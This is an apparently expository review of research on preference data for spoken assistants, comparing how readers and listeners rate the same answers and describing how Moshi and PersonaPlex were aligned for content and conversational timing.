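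### Order, length and time

The second answer scored about 2.6 points higher than the first, a recency effect. The effect was about the same for readers and listeners, so it seems to come from presenting answers one at a time and not from speech itself. Only text can avoid it, by showing both answers at once. Listeners went back to the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of their trials.

An order advantage of 2.6 points is small next to a typical gap of 20 or more, so it will mainly decide close comparisons. Balancing the order evens out the advantage across raters, but it still affects individual choices, and nobody can subtract it from an answer that gives only the letter "B."

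Longer answers scored higher in both groups, but length mattered more in text. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 4.92 extra points from readers and 3.52 from listeners, a difference that is barely significant (p = .045). Some of the longer answers may have been better, but both groups judged the same words, and readers still rewarded length about 40% more. Broukhim and colleagues suggest the gap arises because readers, unlike listeners, can see at a glance how long an answer is.

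This finding and the earlier survey, in which listeners complained that answers were too long, can both be true. The survey used GPT-4 answers with no limit on length, while most answers in PRISM are short, and a listener who wants a few more seconds of information can still object to another minute.

Listeners took 136 seconds per trial on average, while readers took 79. A whole session took listeners 47 minutes and readers 27. Both groups found the task about equally difficult (2.50 for listeners and 2.45 for readers on a five-point scale). Both got faster as they went on, readers more than listeners, but their scores didn't drift. At the study's wage of $12 an hour, one comparison costs about 45 cents in audio and 26 cents in text, before fees. Having nine listeners rate each of 20,000 pairs, the size of SpeechPref, would cost roughly $82,000.

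Whether nine ratings per pair are worth the money depends on how they will be used. A test set needs a trustworthy label on each item. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs and can average out some of the noise, so the same money may be better spent on one rating each for nine times as many pairs. The experiment can't show which is better for training because it trained no models.

### New voices and a spoken history

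The main experiment used one rather neutral voice, and listeners read the conversation before hearing the answers, whereas real users of a voice assistant hear the whole conversation. Two follow-ups with new raters, each using 30 of the 100 pairs, changed these conditions but kept the words the same.

In the first, 48 listeners heard the answers in one of three other voices: a male voice from Kokoro; Serena, a higher female voice from a different program, Qwen3-TTS; or the default voice of Chatterbox, whose pitch varied nearly twice as much as the original's. In the second, the original voice read the answers, but raters also heard the conversation history, either with a single voice for both speakers (22 raters) or with a male voice for the user and the original voice for the assistant (23 raters).

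The table gives the average gap between winner and loser, adjusted for differences between prompts and raters. It also gives the gap divided by the spread of each rater's own scores, which corrects for raters who use only a small part of the slider. The figures for text and the original audio come from the main experiment's raters on the same 30 pairs.

| Follow-up | Version | Gap in points | Gap relative to rater's spread | ICC(2,1) |
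|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Text | 39.0 | 1.40 | 0.147 |
| Voice | Original voice | 27.9 | 1.11 | 0.285 |
| Voice | Kokoro, male | 26.5 | 1.16 | 0.226 |
| Voice | Serena | 26.4 | 1.17 | 0.154 |
| Voice | Chatterbox | 34.7 | 1.33 | 0.266 |
| History | Text | 32.8 | 1.41 | 0.085 |
| History | Audio answers, written history | 18.7 | 1.12 | 0.173 |
| History | All audio, one voice | 15.4 | 1.09 | 0.032 |
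| History | All audio, two voices | 28.3 | 1.31 | 0.069 |

Differences in how people use the slider explain some of the narrower gap. In points, the original listeners' gap was 29% smaller than the readers' on one set of pairs and 43% smaller on the other. Relative to each rater's own spread of ratings, it was about a fifth smaller on both, and that difference remains unexplained.

The gap was just as narrow with the male voice and with Serena, even though listeners scored Serena's sound quality 18.5 points below the original's, so the particular voice doesn't explain the narrow gap. With Chatterbox, the gap moved about 60% of the way back to the readers' level, but with 16 raters, the result in points is not clearly different from either the original voice or text. Chatterbox also spoke at 200 words a minute, compared with 158 for the original, so if it does widen the gap, its pace could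 be the cause as much as its lively pitch.

Pace might also affect how much people favor longer responses. Each extra standard deviation of length added 6.7 points among people who heard Chatterbox and 5.3 among people who read the same pairs, perhaps because a fast voice makes a long answer easier to sit through. With the other two new voices, it added 1.8 and 3.0 points. These estimates are too rough to rely on, but they are a reason not to assume that length bias is always weaker in speech.

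Hearing the history in two voices had a clearer effect, moving the gap about two-thirds of the way from its original audio level back to its text level. Measured in points, the gap was statistically equivalent to the one in text, under a test of whether the remaining difference was smaller than the original difference between audio and text. The increase over the original audio condition narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .053).

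When both speakers had the same voice, the gap stayed narrow, but the ratings had almost no reliability (ICC = 0.032). Many raters gave almost every answer a similar, high score, rather than disagreeing with each other. Ten of the 22 raters had a spread of less than 10 points, compared with two of the 23 who heard two voices. Scores that vary this little automatically produce small gaps.

To see whether fast raters were responsible for the narrow gap, the team split the group by speed. The model showed no differences between answers for the faster half. The slower half had an average gap of 19.6 points, close to the 19.0 in the original audio condition. This suggests that the narrow gap is real for attentive raters who hear one voice throughout, but the evidence comes from about 11 people and a check that the team devised after seeing the data. Hearing one voice play both parts may have bored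 people enough that they stopped trying. The sample may also have been unlucky.

The evidence for the narrow gap is therefore strongest when a fairly neutral voice reads answers to someone who has read the rest of the conversation. Annotation projects may work this way, so using a cut-off taken from text is still risky for them. Conversations with a voice assistant are more like the two-voice version, where listeners' gaps were close to readers'. The difference in gaps may come as much from how researchers set up the task as from listening.

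### How to collect ratings of speech

Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores with a slider rather than only asking raters to choose between two answers. Scores preserve the strength of a preference, and an analyst can correct them for the order of presentation. The researchers still advise balancing the order across raters. A project can collect both scores and choices, as this one did, as long as it records which answer came first. Without that record, the labels have the same problem that reduced alpha to zero.

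A project that has to convert scores into wins and ties should take its cut-off from ratings in the same modality. That advice probably needs to be stricter, because in the follow-ups the typical gap between scores changed with the set of pairs and with how raters received the history. A cut-off from one audio project may therefore not suit the next. Dividing each gap by the spread of that rater's scores removes part of the problem and requires no extra ratings.

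The team suggests about nine raters per answer for good reliability and three for moderate, but acknowledges that nine may not be worth the money when little depends on any one label. A small pilot would give a better number than either, since Wong and Paritosh showed that two ratings per item can be enough to estimate how much each further rater would add. The team also recommends publishing the reliability of single ratings alongside that of the average, because enough raters can make the average look reliable even when individuals agree on very little.

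A more speculative idea is to use listeners' ratings to improve data for text. Length sways listeners less than it sways readers, so including their scores could offset a reward model's learned bias toward long answers. Nobody has tested whether the benefit would justify the extra time, since listeners take almost twice as long per comparison.

The team also concludes that sessions of about an hour are practical, because scores in the main experiment stayed stable while raters became faster. The one-voice follow-up is a reason not to rely on this conclusion. Its median session lasted 46.5 minutes, about as long as in the main audio condition, and nearly half of its raters hardly moved the slider. An attention check at the start, with one absurd answer, can't catch people who lose interest later. Another check near the end would catch them, as would examining the spread of each rater's scores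 before training a model on them.

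## The San Diego experiment: what listeners valued and readers did not

Readers and listeners in the San Diego experiment preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Broukhim and colleagues compared the groups' average scores, so an answer counted as preferred even if it led by a fraction of a point. Agreement rose when they included only prompts with larger leads.

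If we take the 53% at face value, a developer who converts readers' preference pairs to audio is training on labels that are almost random for listeners. But a second group of readers might have disagreed with the first nearly as often, and then speech would explain little of the disagreement between listeners and readers.

### How much agreement to expect

Even if hearing an answer instead of reading it made no difference, readers and listeners could often disagree because the panels are small and the answers are close. If each panel had a 66% chance of picking the answer most people would prefer, two panels would both pick it or both miss it 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time.

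The random halves of each San Diego group were about this inconsistent, agreeing on the winner in 54% to 56% of the 30 pairs from the conversation-history follow-up. Full panels are larger, so two of them with the same preferences would agree more often, on a little under 60% of these pairs. This estimate uses the averaging formula for reliability and assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

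The readers agreed on 18 of the same 30 pairs (60%) with the follow-up group that heard the whole conversation in one voice. Two panels of readers would probably agree with each other about as often. This is weak evidence that speech made no difference, because there were only 30 pairs and the one-voice group's ratings had almost no reliability.

The full set of 100 pairs was noisy too. A single rating matched the panel's choice 60% of the time in audio and 61% in text, even though that rating counted toward the panel's result. With 100 prompts, an observed agreement rate of 53% is consistent with a true rate of about 43% to 63%, so readers and listeners could have unrelated preferences or agree as often as two panels of readers would.

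*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), which examines software for scoring synthetic speech, has the same figure, even though everyone listened. Fifteen people heard each pair of clips from four commercial text-to-speech systems. When the researchers split the fifteen into random halves, the halves' majority choices agreed 53% of the time. On another collection, where many clips had audible faults, the halves agreed 81% of the time. People's choices can look random when both options are good, even if everyone receives them in the same form.

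A statistical model of the San Diego ratings gives better evidence that speech matters. Broukhim and colleagues compared two versions of it. In one, hearing answers instead of reading them shifts scores by the same amount for every prompt. In the other, which fitted the data substantially better, each prompt has its own shift, called a random slope. The average shift was not significantly different from zero, so neither speech nor text had a clear overall advantage, but the shifts varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 12.93 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve, speech raised or lowered scores by up to 13 points for about two-thirds of the prompts, and by more for the rest.

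Unlike the count of 53, this test allows for chance variation between ratings. Random slopes improve the fit only if the differences between prompts are larger than that variation would produce. The test also uses the size of each difference, whereas the count gives a one-point lead the same weight as a 40-point lead.

It still isn't clear from the slopes how many of the winners really changed. A strong favorite can lose 13 points and still win, and some of the variation may come from both answers to a prompt rising or falling together. Speech probably changes how people judge the answers to some prompts, but an unknown share of the 47 disagreements would also have happened between two groups of readers. To find out how many, researchers would need a second panel for each modality to judge the same pairs, so they could compare agreement within a modality with agreement across the two.

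### The three largest reversals

Broukhim and colleagues ranked the prompts by how much one answer's lead over the other changed between text and audio. The winner changed in each of the top three cases:

| Request | Answer | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | A: three facts | 82.2 | 58.2 |
| | B: one fact | 47.8 | 90.7 |
| A six-month wrestling story | A: the plainer story | 72.9 | 72.6 |
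| | B: a richer story that breaks off | 44.9 | 90.1 |
| Something lighter to watch | A: a recommendation | 66.4 | 75.2 |
| | B: a recommendation, then invented dialogue | 68.4 | 33.7 |

In the fish example, the lead went from 34.4 points for A to 32.5 for B, a change of 66.9. The other two changes were 45.5 and 43.5 points. A rough calculation from the leftover variation in the 30-pair set suggests that chance alone would typically change a lead by about 14 points, and that the largest change among 100 prompts would be around 37. The fish result is far above that, and the other two are somewhat above it. All three changes would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated, because they are the most extreme of 100 results.

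The person who asked about fish wanted "an interesting fact." One reader praised A for giving facts as requested and complained that B "only gave one." A listener objected that A "went off course" with three. A reader can skim the extra facts, but a listener has to sit through them. The listeners' preference also matched the request better, since the person asked for one fact.

For the wrestling story, readers' preference was better justified. The user asked for a plot covering six months. In answer B, the champion was crowned after three, and the story then stopped partway through. Readers marked it down heavily, while listeners gave it one of the highest averages of the three cases. A's score hardly moved, so the reversal came from B gaining 45 points. Listeners noticed something wrong with the ending. One wrote, "B has glitch sounds. B tells a much better story though." They seem to have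 missed the timeline error, or cared less about it. To check it, they would have had to track the months through 72 seconds of narration or replay the clip, whereas a reader can look back up the page. Munz, in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, compares this to the difference between hearing a waiter recite the day's specials and reading a printed menu.

In the last case, answer B gave a reasonable film recommendation and then invented more of the conversation, a fault that was common in older models. Readers mentioned "extra junk" and odd formatting but scored the two answers almost equally, with B two points ahead. Listeners scored B more than 40 points below A, and one wrote that it "just went off the rails." A reader can recognize the extra lines as a mistake and skip them. In the audio version, a single voice presumably read both sides of the invented conversation, which would make the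 assistant sound as if it were talking to itself.

In all three cases, a speech model trained on readers' labels would learn something that listeners dislike. The labels would reward two unwanted facts and barely discourage the invented dialogue. But listeners' labels are not always better. In the wrestling case, they would reward an answer that ignored part of the request, because the mistake was hard to hear. A developer who wants spoken answers to be both pleasant and correct might use listeners to judge wording and length, and readers or software to verify any requirements.

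Broukhim and colleagues suggest that readers have an advantage with content they can verify, while listeners respond more to content they experience, such as a story. To look for this pattern, they had a language model sort the 100 prompts into types, then repeated the sorting with a model from another family. The two models agreed on 75% of the prompts. Differences between modalities were largest for open-ended and creative requests and smallest for factual questions and explanations. But there were only six open-ended requests and three creative ones, so a single prompt, such as the one for the wrestling story, can strongly affect the result. Adding the types to an analysis that already included the difference in length between the two answers did not significantly improve its predictions (p = .22). Length explained only about 5% of the variation, so it remains mostly unknown why some prompts'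 results change in speech.

### What raters wrote about their choices

The raters' explanations are another way to look for a difference between listeners and readers. Listeners wrote 347 and readers wrote 311, for a total of 658. About two-thirds of the comparisons have no explanation.

Broukhim and colleagues reduced words to their stems, so that "helps" and "helpful" both counted as "help," which left 223 terms. For each term, they tested whether the share of explanations containing it differed between readers and listeners, correcting for the number of tests. They set aside words that only make sense for one modality. Listeners used "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail," "response" and "give" more often.

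The team thinks listeners tended to judge an answer by whether it served the person, while readers looked more at its depth and detail. They call the listeners' reasons user-oriented criteria. If this is right, a reward model trained on listeners' preferences instead of readers' would learn to reward answers for giving people what they came for rather than for thoroughness.

Word counts are weak evidence for such a claim. The differences are statistically significant but not large. Phi, a measure of association that runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), is between 0.12 and 0.16 for the five words. For example, if a fifth of all explanations mentioned the user, about 25% of listeners' explanations and 14% of readers' would do so. The test also treats every explanation as independent, although one person could write up to 20, so a few listeners who habitually wrote "the user" could account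 for much of the difference.

Word counts also don't show why people used a word. "Help" appears in both "this helps" and "this doesn't help." Readers may have written "response" more often because listeners had other words for what they heard, such as "clip." The listener who disliked the three fish facts wrote that "the user simply asked" for one. That comment counts toward the user-oriented total, but it is a complaint that the answer was too long and didn't follow the request. The reader who praised the same answer also said that it did what the user wanted, without using the word "user."

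Detail and helpfulness also overlap, because people often find detailed answers helpful. In a stronger test, raters would score each answer separately for helpfulness and depth, or people would sort the written reasons without knowing which group wrote them.

### Does a voice make the assistant seem more like a person?

Listeners may apply user-oriented criteria because people treat a voice as more of a person, and judge a person by whether they are being helpful. Broukhim and colleagues base this explanation on an earlier experiment. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 2,165 US adults to one of four versions of a simulated chatbot. Two versions answered in text only, and the other two showed the same text while a synthetic female voice read it aloud. Within each pair, one chatbot called itself "I" and the other "the system."

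Participants clicked a button to ask the chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers apart from the opening words. After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the chatbot's overall trustworthiness and scored it from 1 to 5 on authenticity, humanism, awareness, realism and competence. Cohn and colleagues added these five scores to get a score out of 25 for anthropomorphism, which is how far people attribute human qualities to something.

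Adding the voice raised the anthropomorphism score. The reported coefficient is 0.36, which means the groups differed by about 0.7 points if the team used the usual form of its coding scheme. The effect is statistically clear because the sample is large (p < .001), but it is small on a scale with a maximum of 25. Whether the chatbot said "I" made no difference to the score.

People who heard the voice also rated the answers as more accurate, though the text they saw was the same. The size of this effect varied by subject. The voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot, how risky its mistakes seemed, or whether they planned to check its answers.

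Later work supports the main result. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,530 adults from four generations. Speech with text again raised both anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy. Gen Z participants, then aged 18 to 26, gave lower scores overall, but the voice affected all generations similarly.

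These experiments make it plausible that the San Diego listeners saw the assistant as a little more human, but they leave gaps in the explanation. Everyone who heard the voice could also read the answer, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a voice to text, while the San Diego listeners had no text of the answers. Cohn's participants also never chose between two answers or explained their ratings, so the experiments don't show that seeing an assistant as human leads people to judge it by how much it helps. Because the voice's effect was only 0.7 points, that link would have to be strong to explain much of the San Diego result.

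The effect on perceived accuracy may be the more important finding for voice assistants. If a voice makes people more likely to believe an answer, a wrong answer can do more harm when spoken. Cohn and colleagues recommend using a voice only when the model is likely to be right or, where that isn't possible, making the voice sound uncertain and naming the source of the information. They also see benefits, such as helping patients follow a treatment plan.

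Another explanation doesn't depend on the assistant seeming human. Listeners can't look back over a spoken answer, so they may judge it by the overall impression they form as they hear it, while readers can examine individual points. "It helped" is a natural way to describe an overall impression, and "it gave more detail" is easier to say with the details in view. The wrestling story fits this explanation well because listeners admired it as a whole and overlooked the missing months. The fish fact fits less well because the listener's objection was specific.

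If the cause is anthropomorphism, a more human voice should make listeners mention the user more often. If the cause is memory, showing listeners a transcript after the clip should make them judge more like readers. The San Diego follow-ups with new voices and spoken histories measured how far apart people's scores were and tested neither prediction.

### Prompts that depend on the conversation

The clearest pattern is that readers and listeners disagreed more often on prompts that make sense only with the preceding turn. The request for something "a little lighter" to watch looks like one of these, because "lighter" implies a comparison with an earlier suggestion. Readers and listeners preferred different answers for 68% of the 40 such prompts, compared with 35% of the 60 self-contained ones.

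This contrast is harder to explain as noise than the overall figure. Unreliable ratings push agreement toward 50% but not systematically below it, and agreement on the context-dependent prompts was only about 32%. Coin tosses would produce a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 4% of the time. On self-contained prompts, readers and listeners agreed 65% of the time, which could be close to the maximum for panels of this size on such prompts.

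Broukhim and colleagues suggest that hearing an answer instead of reading it may change how much people care whether it follows on from the previous turn, but the direction of the change is unclear. Listeners might notice a poor fit more easily because they experience the answer as the next thing someone says, or they might forget the earlier message while concentrating on the clip.

The experiment's setup could also explain the difference, because listeners had to connect a written history with spoken answers, while readers had everything as text. The follow-up with spoken histories might have settled this, but its groups were too small to identify winners reliably for individual prompts.

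Context-dependent prompts also come from later in a conversation, where the two answers tend to be more alike. That would make people's choices less consistent and could explain part of the difference between 35% and 68%, but not a reversal rate above 50%. The winner changed for about ten of the 12 prompts that the language models classed as follow-up requests. This may well be the same pattern, since a follow-up usually depends on what came before.

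Anyone adapting text preferences for a voice assistant could still use the contrast to decide where to pay listeners for labels. Readers' labels look safer for self-contained questions than for replies in the middle of a conversation, which are much of what a voice assistant has to produce.

### Higher scores from listeners

Readers in the San Diego experiment scored the answers only 0.4 points higher on average than the people who originally held the conversations for PRISM. Listeners scored them 7.3 points higher (p < .001). This fits the finding by Cohn and colleagues that people judge the same information more favorably when a voice accompanies it.

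The 7.3-point difference seems to conflict with the lack of an overall shift between modalities, but the two analyses treat the raters differently. The comparison with PRISM uses the average rating for each answer and doesn't account for the chance that these listeners happened to be more generous people than the readers. The main model does account for differences between raters, and there the overall effect of modality was not significant. The 7.3-point difference is therefore only tentative evidence that people rate more generously when they listen.

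A uniform increase wouldn't affect preference pairs, because both answers would gain equally. It would matter to a company that compares the average rating of its voice assistant with that of its text chatbot, because the voice version could score several points higher with the same words.

The match between readers and PRISM's participants is also limited evidence that they preferred the same answers. PRISM's participants were judging answers to their own messages and knew what they had wanted. People who didn't write the messages can reach the same average while disagreeing with them about which answer is better, as San Diego's readers and listeners disagreed.

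### Who the raters were and what they judged

The 94 raters all lived in the United States. Of these, 83 were native English speakers, and about 63% were white. PRISM's participants were far more international, so many of the raters were judging answers to people from other countries. The experiment offers little information about listeners who use English as a second language. They might find long spoken answers harder to follow, or rely more on rereading text.

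The content was mostly everyday questions, opinions and advice. Broukhim and colleagues left out offensive material, exchanges about safety, and exchanges in which the model refused a request. None of the prompts asked for code. The results therefore don't show whether people react differently to a spoken refusal, or to a spoken answer about something dangerous or distressing, where tone could matter a great deal.

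The answers also had faults that are much rarer in current assistants, such as inventing the user's next message. Broukhim and colleagues deliberately kept answers that broke off early, reasoning that real voice systems can stop early too. With fewer such faults, reversals like the one over the film recommendation should become rarer. The fish reversal could still occur, because a current model can just as easily give three facts to someone who asked for one.

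## Moshi: preference data from live conversations, including timing

The San Diego raters judged finished recordings, so no answer could start too late or talk over them. Both faults are common in live conversation. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) turned such faults into preference pairs. They worked with Kyutai, the Paris research lab that built Moshi, and used conversations between Moshi and members of the public.

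### Three parallel streams

*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found people overlap for 10 to 20% of the time they spend talking. A system that strictly takes turns can't reproduce this, so the team built Moshi without turns. Like many full-duplex models, it works in short steps, each 80 milliseconds long (12.5 per second), and it outputs silence when it isn't speaking. Software called a codec turns each speaker's audio in a step into eight tokens, numbered codes that a language model can process like pieces of words.

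Moshi uses separate streams for the user's audio, its own audio, and its own text. At each step, the model produces one text token just before the audio. This token is either a piece of a word it is about to say or padding that adds no text. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream the Inner Monologue. It lets Moshi draw on the 7-billion-parameter text model at its core, and it made the speech more factual and better worded.

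Padding in Moshi's text stream fills silences and the time while a word is still being spoken, so the stream encodes timing as well as wording. A run of padding while the user talks keeps Moshi quiet, and the first word after it starts a reply. In practice, Moshi can respond within about 200 milliseconds, close to the 230-millisecond average gap between human speakers across ten languages.

### From a conversation to a preference pair

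The team asked users not to share personal information but otherwise let them talk to Moshi about anything. Speech recognition transcribed each conversation and recorded when each word was spoken. The team then discarded the users' audio for privacy and kept Moshi's.

Mistral Large 2, a text model, used the transcripts to score each of Moshi's replies on seven axes: helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, tone, interrupting the user, and failing to respond. It judged tone from the words alone. Because language models are unreliable at comparing timestamps, the team also used ordinary code to detect timing faults.

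When the content of a reply was bad, Mistral Large 2 corrected it or wrote a new one. It was instructed to change as little as possible and to keep replies short, informal and cheerful. In the example it received, the correction changes the number of ounces in a pound from 17 to 16. The original reply became the rejected response and its replacement the preferred one.

When Moshi cut the user off, the preferred response started after the user finished and reused Moshi's words if they were good enough. When Moshi stayed silent, the silence was the rejected response and an answer from Mistral Large 2 was the preferred one.

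A conversation printed in the paper shows how a timing pair would work. A user who is planning a trip to Australia says "Can you help me?" between 24.44 and 25.55 seconds into the recording. Moshi starts to ask about the user's plans at 25.03, about half a second too early. In a pair made from this moment, the reply at 25.03 would be rejected and a reply after 25.55 preferred, even if both had the same words. (This conversation is from the trained model, so training did not end the interruptions.)

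*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026), a test of full-duplex models, counts overlaps of up to 0.4 seconds as normal changes of speaker. A rule that always prefers the later start could make a model more hesitant than people are.

Training Moshi requires the user's audio stream, so the team had to replace the recordings they had discarded. They used text-to-speech to recreate the users' speech, with each word at its original time, and to voice new replies in Moshi's voice. This preserves pauses and rhythm but loses the speaker's identity and much of the emotion. A user who sounded upset may sound neutral in the training data, so Moshi can't learn much from the pairs about responding to tone of voice.

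### How many pairs, and whose preferences

The team made 283,740 pairs. Many came from the same conversation as another pair and shared part of its context. Keeping only pairs with unique contexts left 154,301. Of these, 57% had only a timing fault, 20% only a content fault, and 23% both. Among the timing-only pairs, Moshi had failed to answer in 82% and cut the user off in 18%.

The final training mix had 93,490 pairs. Only 27% of them had timing faults alone, and 64% of those were interruptions, which works out to about 16,000 interruptions and 9,000 silences. That is far fewer silences than the roughly 72,000 among the pairs with unique contexts.

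No human stated a preference in any of these pairs. Users supplied the conversations, and a text model and a few rules determined what was wrong with the replies. Wu and colleagues point out that users also react to replies, for example by sounding annoyed or repeating a question. But the judge's printed instructions were to evaluate each reply against the turns before it, so it was not supposed to score the user's reaction. A system that used those reactions would be closer to learning from users' own preferences.

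### Training on the text stream alone

Wu and colleagues used DPO with two changes. They divided each response's contribution by its length, and they counted only the probabilities of text tokens:

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log( π_θ(T_w | x, A_w, U_w) / π_ref(T_w | x, A_w, U_w) ) − (β/|y_l|) log( π_θ(T_l | x, A_l, U_l) / π_ref(T_l | x, A_l, U_l) ) ) ]

The notation follows the original DPO loss, with x as the conversation so far. T is Moshi's text stream, A is its audio, and U is the user's audio during the response. |y| is the length of the response, and the team set β to 0.3. The audio affects the result because the model predicts each text token from what both sides have said so far, but the loss doesn't directly reward Moshi for making any particular sound more likely.

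Dividing each reply's log-probability by its length keeps long replies from dominating training. A 10-second reply has 125 text tokens and a 2-second reply has 25. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the log-probability rises by about 1.24 for the long reply and 0.25 for the short one. After dividing by length, both rise by about 0.01. In the team's tests, length-normalized DPO raised the average question-answering score from 36.1 to 39.2, while ordinary DPO raised it only to 36.2.

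The team left out the audio tokens because including them made training unstable and the results worse. Adding a separate DPO loss for audio lowered the question-answering score to 35.3, below the score without preference training. Combining text and audio in a single loss gave 35.5.

Audio is likely a poor signal here, partly because people can say the same words in countless ways. To find the true probability of a reply, the model would have to consider all of them, which is not feasible. The pairs also differ in content and timing, and the preferred response doesn't necessarily sound better. Some of the difference in sound may come from the text-to-speech software. *WavAlign* directly addresses the broader problem of training words and sound together.

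### Better answers, and too much talking

The team tested factual knowledge with three sets of spoken questions and safety with two sets of requests, one of which also tests whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. After training, the average score rose from 36.1 to 39.2 on the questions and from 70.9 to 77.8 on safety. When a user asked how to break into a house, the original Moshi offered tips, while the trained version refused and asked if it could help with something else.

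To find out which pairs were responsible, the team trained separate versions on different parts of the data:

| Training pairs | Number | Questions | Safety | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
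| All with unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Surprisingly, pairs about silence improved factual answers more than pairs that corrected the content. This may be partly because there were more than twice as many silence pairs. Each one also contrasts a complete answer from a stronger text model with no answer, so the model may have learned to answer more often or at greater length, which would give it more chances to say something correct. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

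The drawback appears in the last column, replay length, which is the number of words Moshi produces before it reaches 20 padding tokens. It rises when the model talks for longer or leaves less space between words. Training only on silences raised it from 20.8 to 88.5. Every one of those pairs favored speaking over silence, so they gave the model no training signal for when to stop.

Interruption pairs alone did little to fix this, as the table shows. Cutting the number of silences helped more, but replay length with the final mix was still about two and a half times the original. Cho and colleagues' listeners, who mostly complained that spoken answers were too long, might have disliked the increase. Raising β to 2.0 reduced replay length further, to 34.5, and slightly improved safety, but the question-answering score fell to 38.2.

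The same pairs also improved a version of Moshi with a slightly different female voice. Its safety score rose from 66.2 to 77.2 and its question-answering score from 37.2 to 38.2, but its replay length went from 19.3 to 91.3. Early experiments suggested that training could fail altogether if the new voice was very different. Preference data for speech is therefore partly tied to the voice in which it was made, even without an audio loss.

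Some problems did not show up in the scores. For example, models trained only on content faults sometimes made noises when the user was silent. The researchers had to talk to the models to catch such problems.

### Human raters who read transcripts

For the human evaluation, fluent English speakers talked to the original and trained models for 30 seconds to a little over two minutes. They received broad topics, such as asking for a book recommendation, and some tried to get unsafe answers. The team collected four hours of conversation with each model.

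Other people then read transcripts of the conversations and scored each from 0 to 4 on coherence and flow, engagement, and relevance and helpfulness. After filtering, the analysis used 99 conversations per model. In conversations of around 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on all three. At around 90 and 120 seconds, it was still more engaging, but the results for coherence and relevance were mixed. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the training pairs came from the first bad reply in a conversation.

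The raters read timestamped transcripts and never heard the conversations. A careful rater could work out from the timestamps that one speaker had started before the other finished, but not whether the overlap felt rude, natural or hardly noticeable. Raters also couldn't tell whether the voice sounded rushed, which matters because training had pushed the model to talk more. The San Diego experiment is another reason for caution, because its readers and listeners often preferred different answers.

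The scoring guide may also have favored the trained model. It gave the highest engagement score to a chatbot that asks clarifying questions and encourages the user to continue, and the lowest to one that gives very brief answers with no follow-up. A talkative model can therefore score well even if users would rather it stopped talking. The evaluation did not include the preferences of the people who held the conversations. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting such ratings in future, along with listening tests.

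The evaluation also didn't test the effect of training alone. For the live conversations, the team applied a "padding multiplier" of 2 to the trained model, a value they chose by trying it out. This setting presumably makes padding more likely and so slows the model down. Adjusting the model this way is sensible for making a product usable, but it means the team settled how much the model talked, rather than the preference data.

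### Rewarding timing directly

A preference pair shows the model one bad moment to speak and one good one. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), a team from Kyutai and Gradium, another Paris company, replaced the pairs with scores for the model's own attempts. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, they applied this method to Moshi and to PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built from Moshi. Roy, Raiman and colleagues describe in *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* how they added control over the voice through a sample recording and over the assistant's role through written instructions.

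Ohashi and colleagues took short clips from recordings of two people talking. The model hears one person's side and generates the other several times. A reward function scores each attempt, and the method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four attempts answer after 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 seconds and faster answers earn higher rewards, training makes the first two more likely.

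The reward depends on the kind of clip:

- When the user pauses mid-thought, the model loses reward if it says more than a very short sound.
- When the user finishes a turn, a shorter delay earns more.
- When the user is telling a long story, the model earns reward for short sounds such as "mhmm" close to where the human listener made them, and loses it for extra sounds or for taking over.
- When the user interrupts, the delay is measured from the end of the interruption.

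Because rewarding speed could produce fast but nonsensical replies, in the clips about finished turns and interruptions a text model also scores the transcript of each reply for relevance and naturalness. As in the work by Wu and colleagues, training adjusts only the probabilities of text tokens.

The rewards have to balance one another. When the team removed the clips of pauses, Moshi answered faster but spoke during 74% of test pauses, up from 42%. When they removed the clips of finished turns, it waited too long to answer, and its average delay rose from 0.12 to 0.30 seconds. Silence pairs caused the same problem for Wu and colleagues, since a model trained on only one kind of timing error tends to make the opposite one.

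The choice of training recordings also affected safety. The team trained one version of each model on Fisher, a collection of phone calls between strangers, and another on Seamless Interaction, which includes both natural and acted conversations. After training on Fisher, PersonaPlex scored lower on safety tasks, and its score for handling hazardous requests fell from 3.26 to 3.00 out of 5. In one example, it responded to a harmful request with short, agreeable sounds such as "Yeah." These backchannels can make a listener seem attentive, but after a harmful request they can sound like consent. The Seamless version did not have this problem, and Kyutai released that version of both models.

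### A second test of the released models

Ohashi and colleagues reported improvements on almost every measure. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HiPLEX*, later tested the released models on the same benchmark and got different results. The table gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning in each test:

| Measure | Model | Ohashi and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
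| Speaks during a natural pause | Moshi | 53% → 46% | 58% → 60% |
| | PersonaPlex | 44% → 36% | 43% → 38% |
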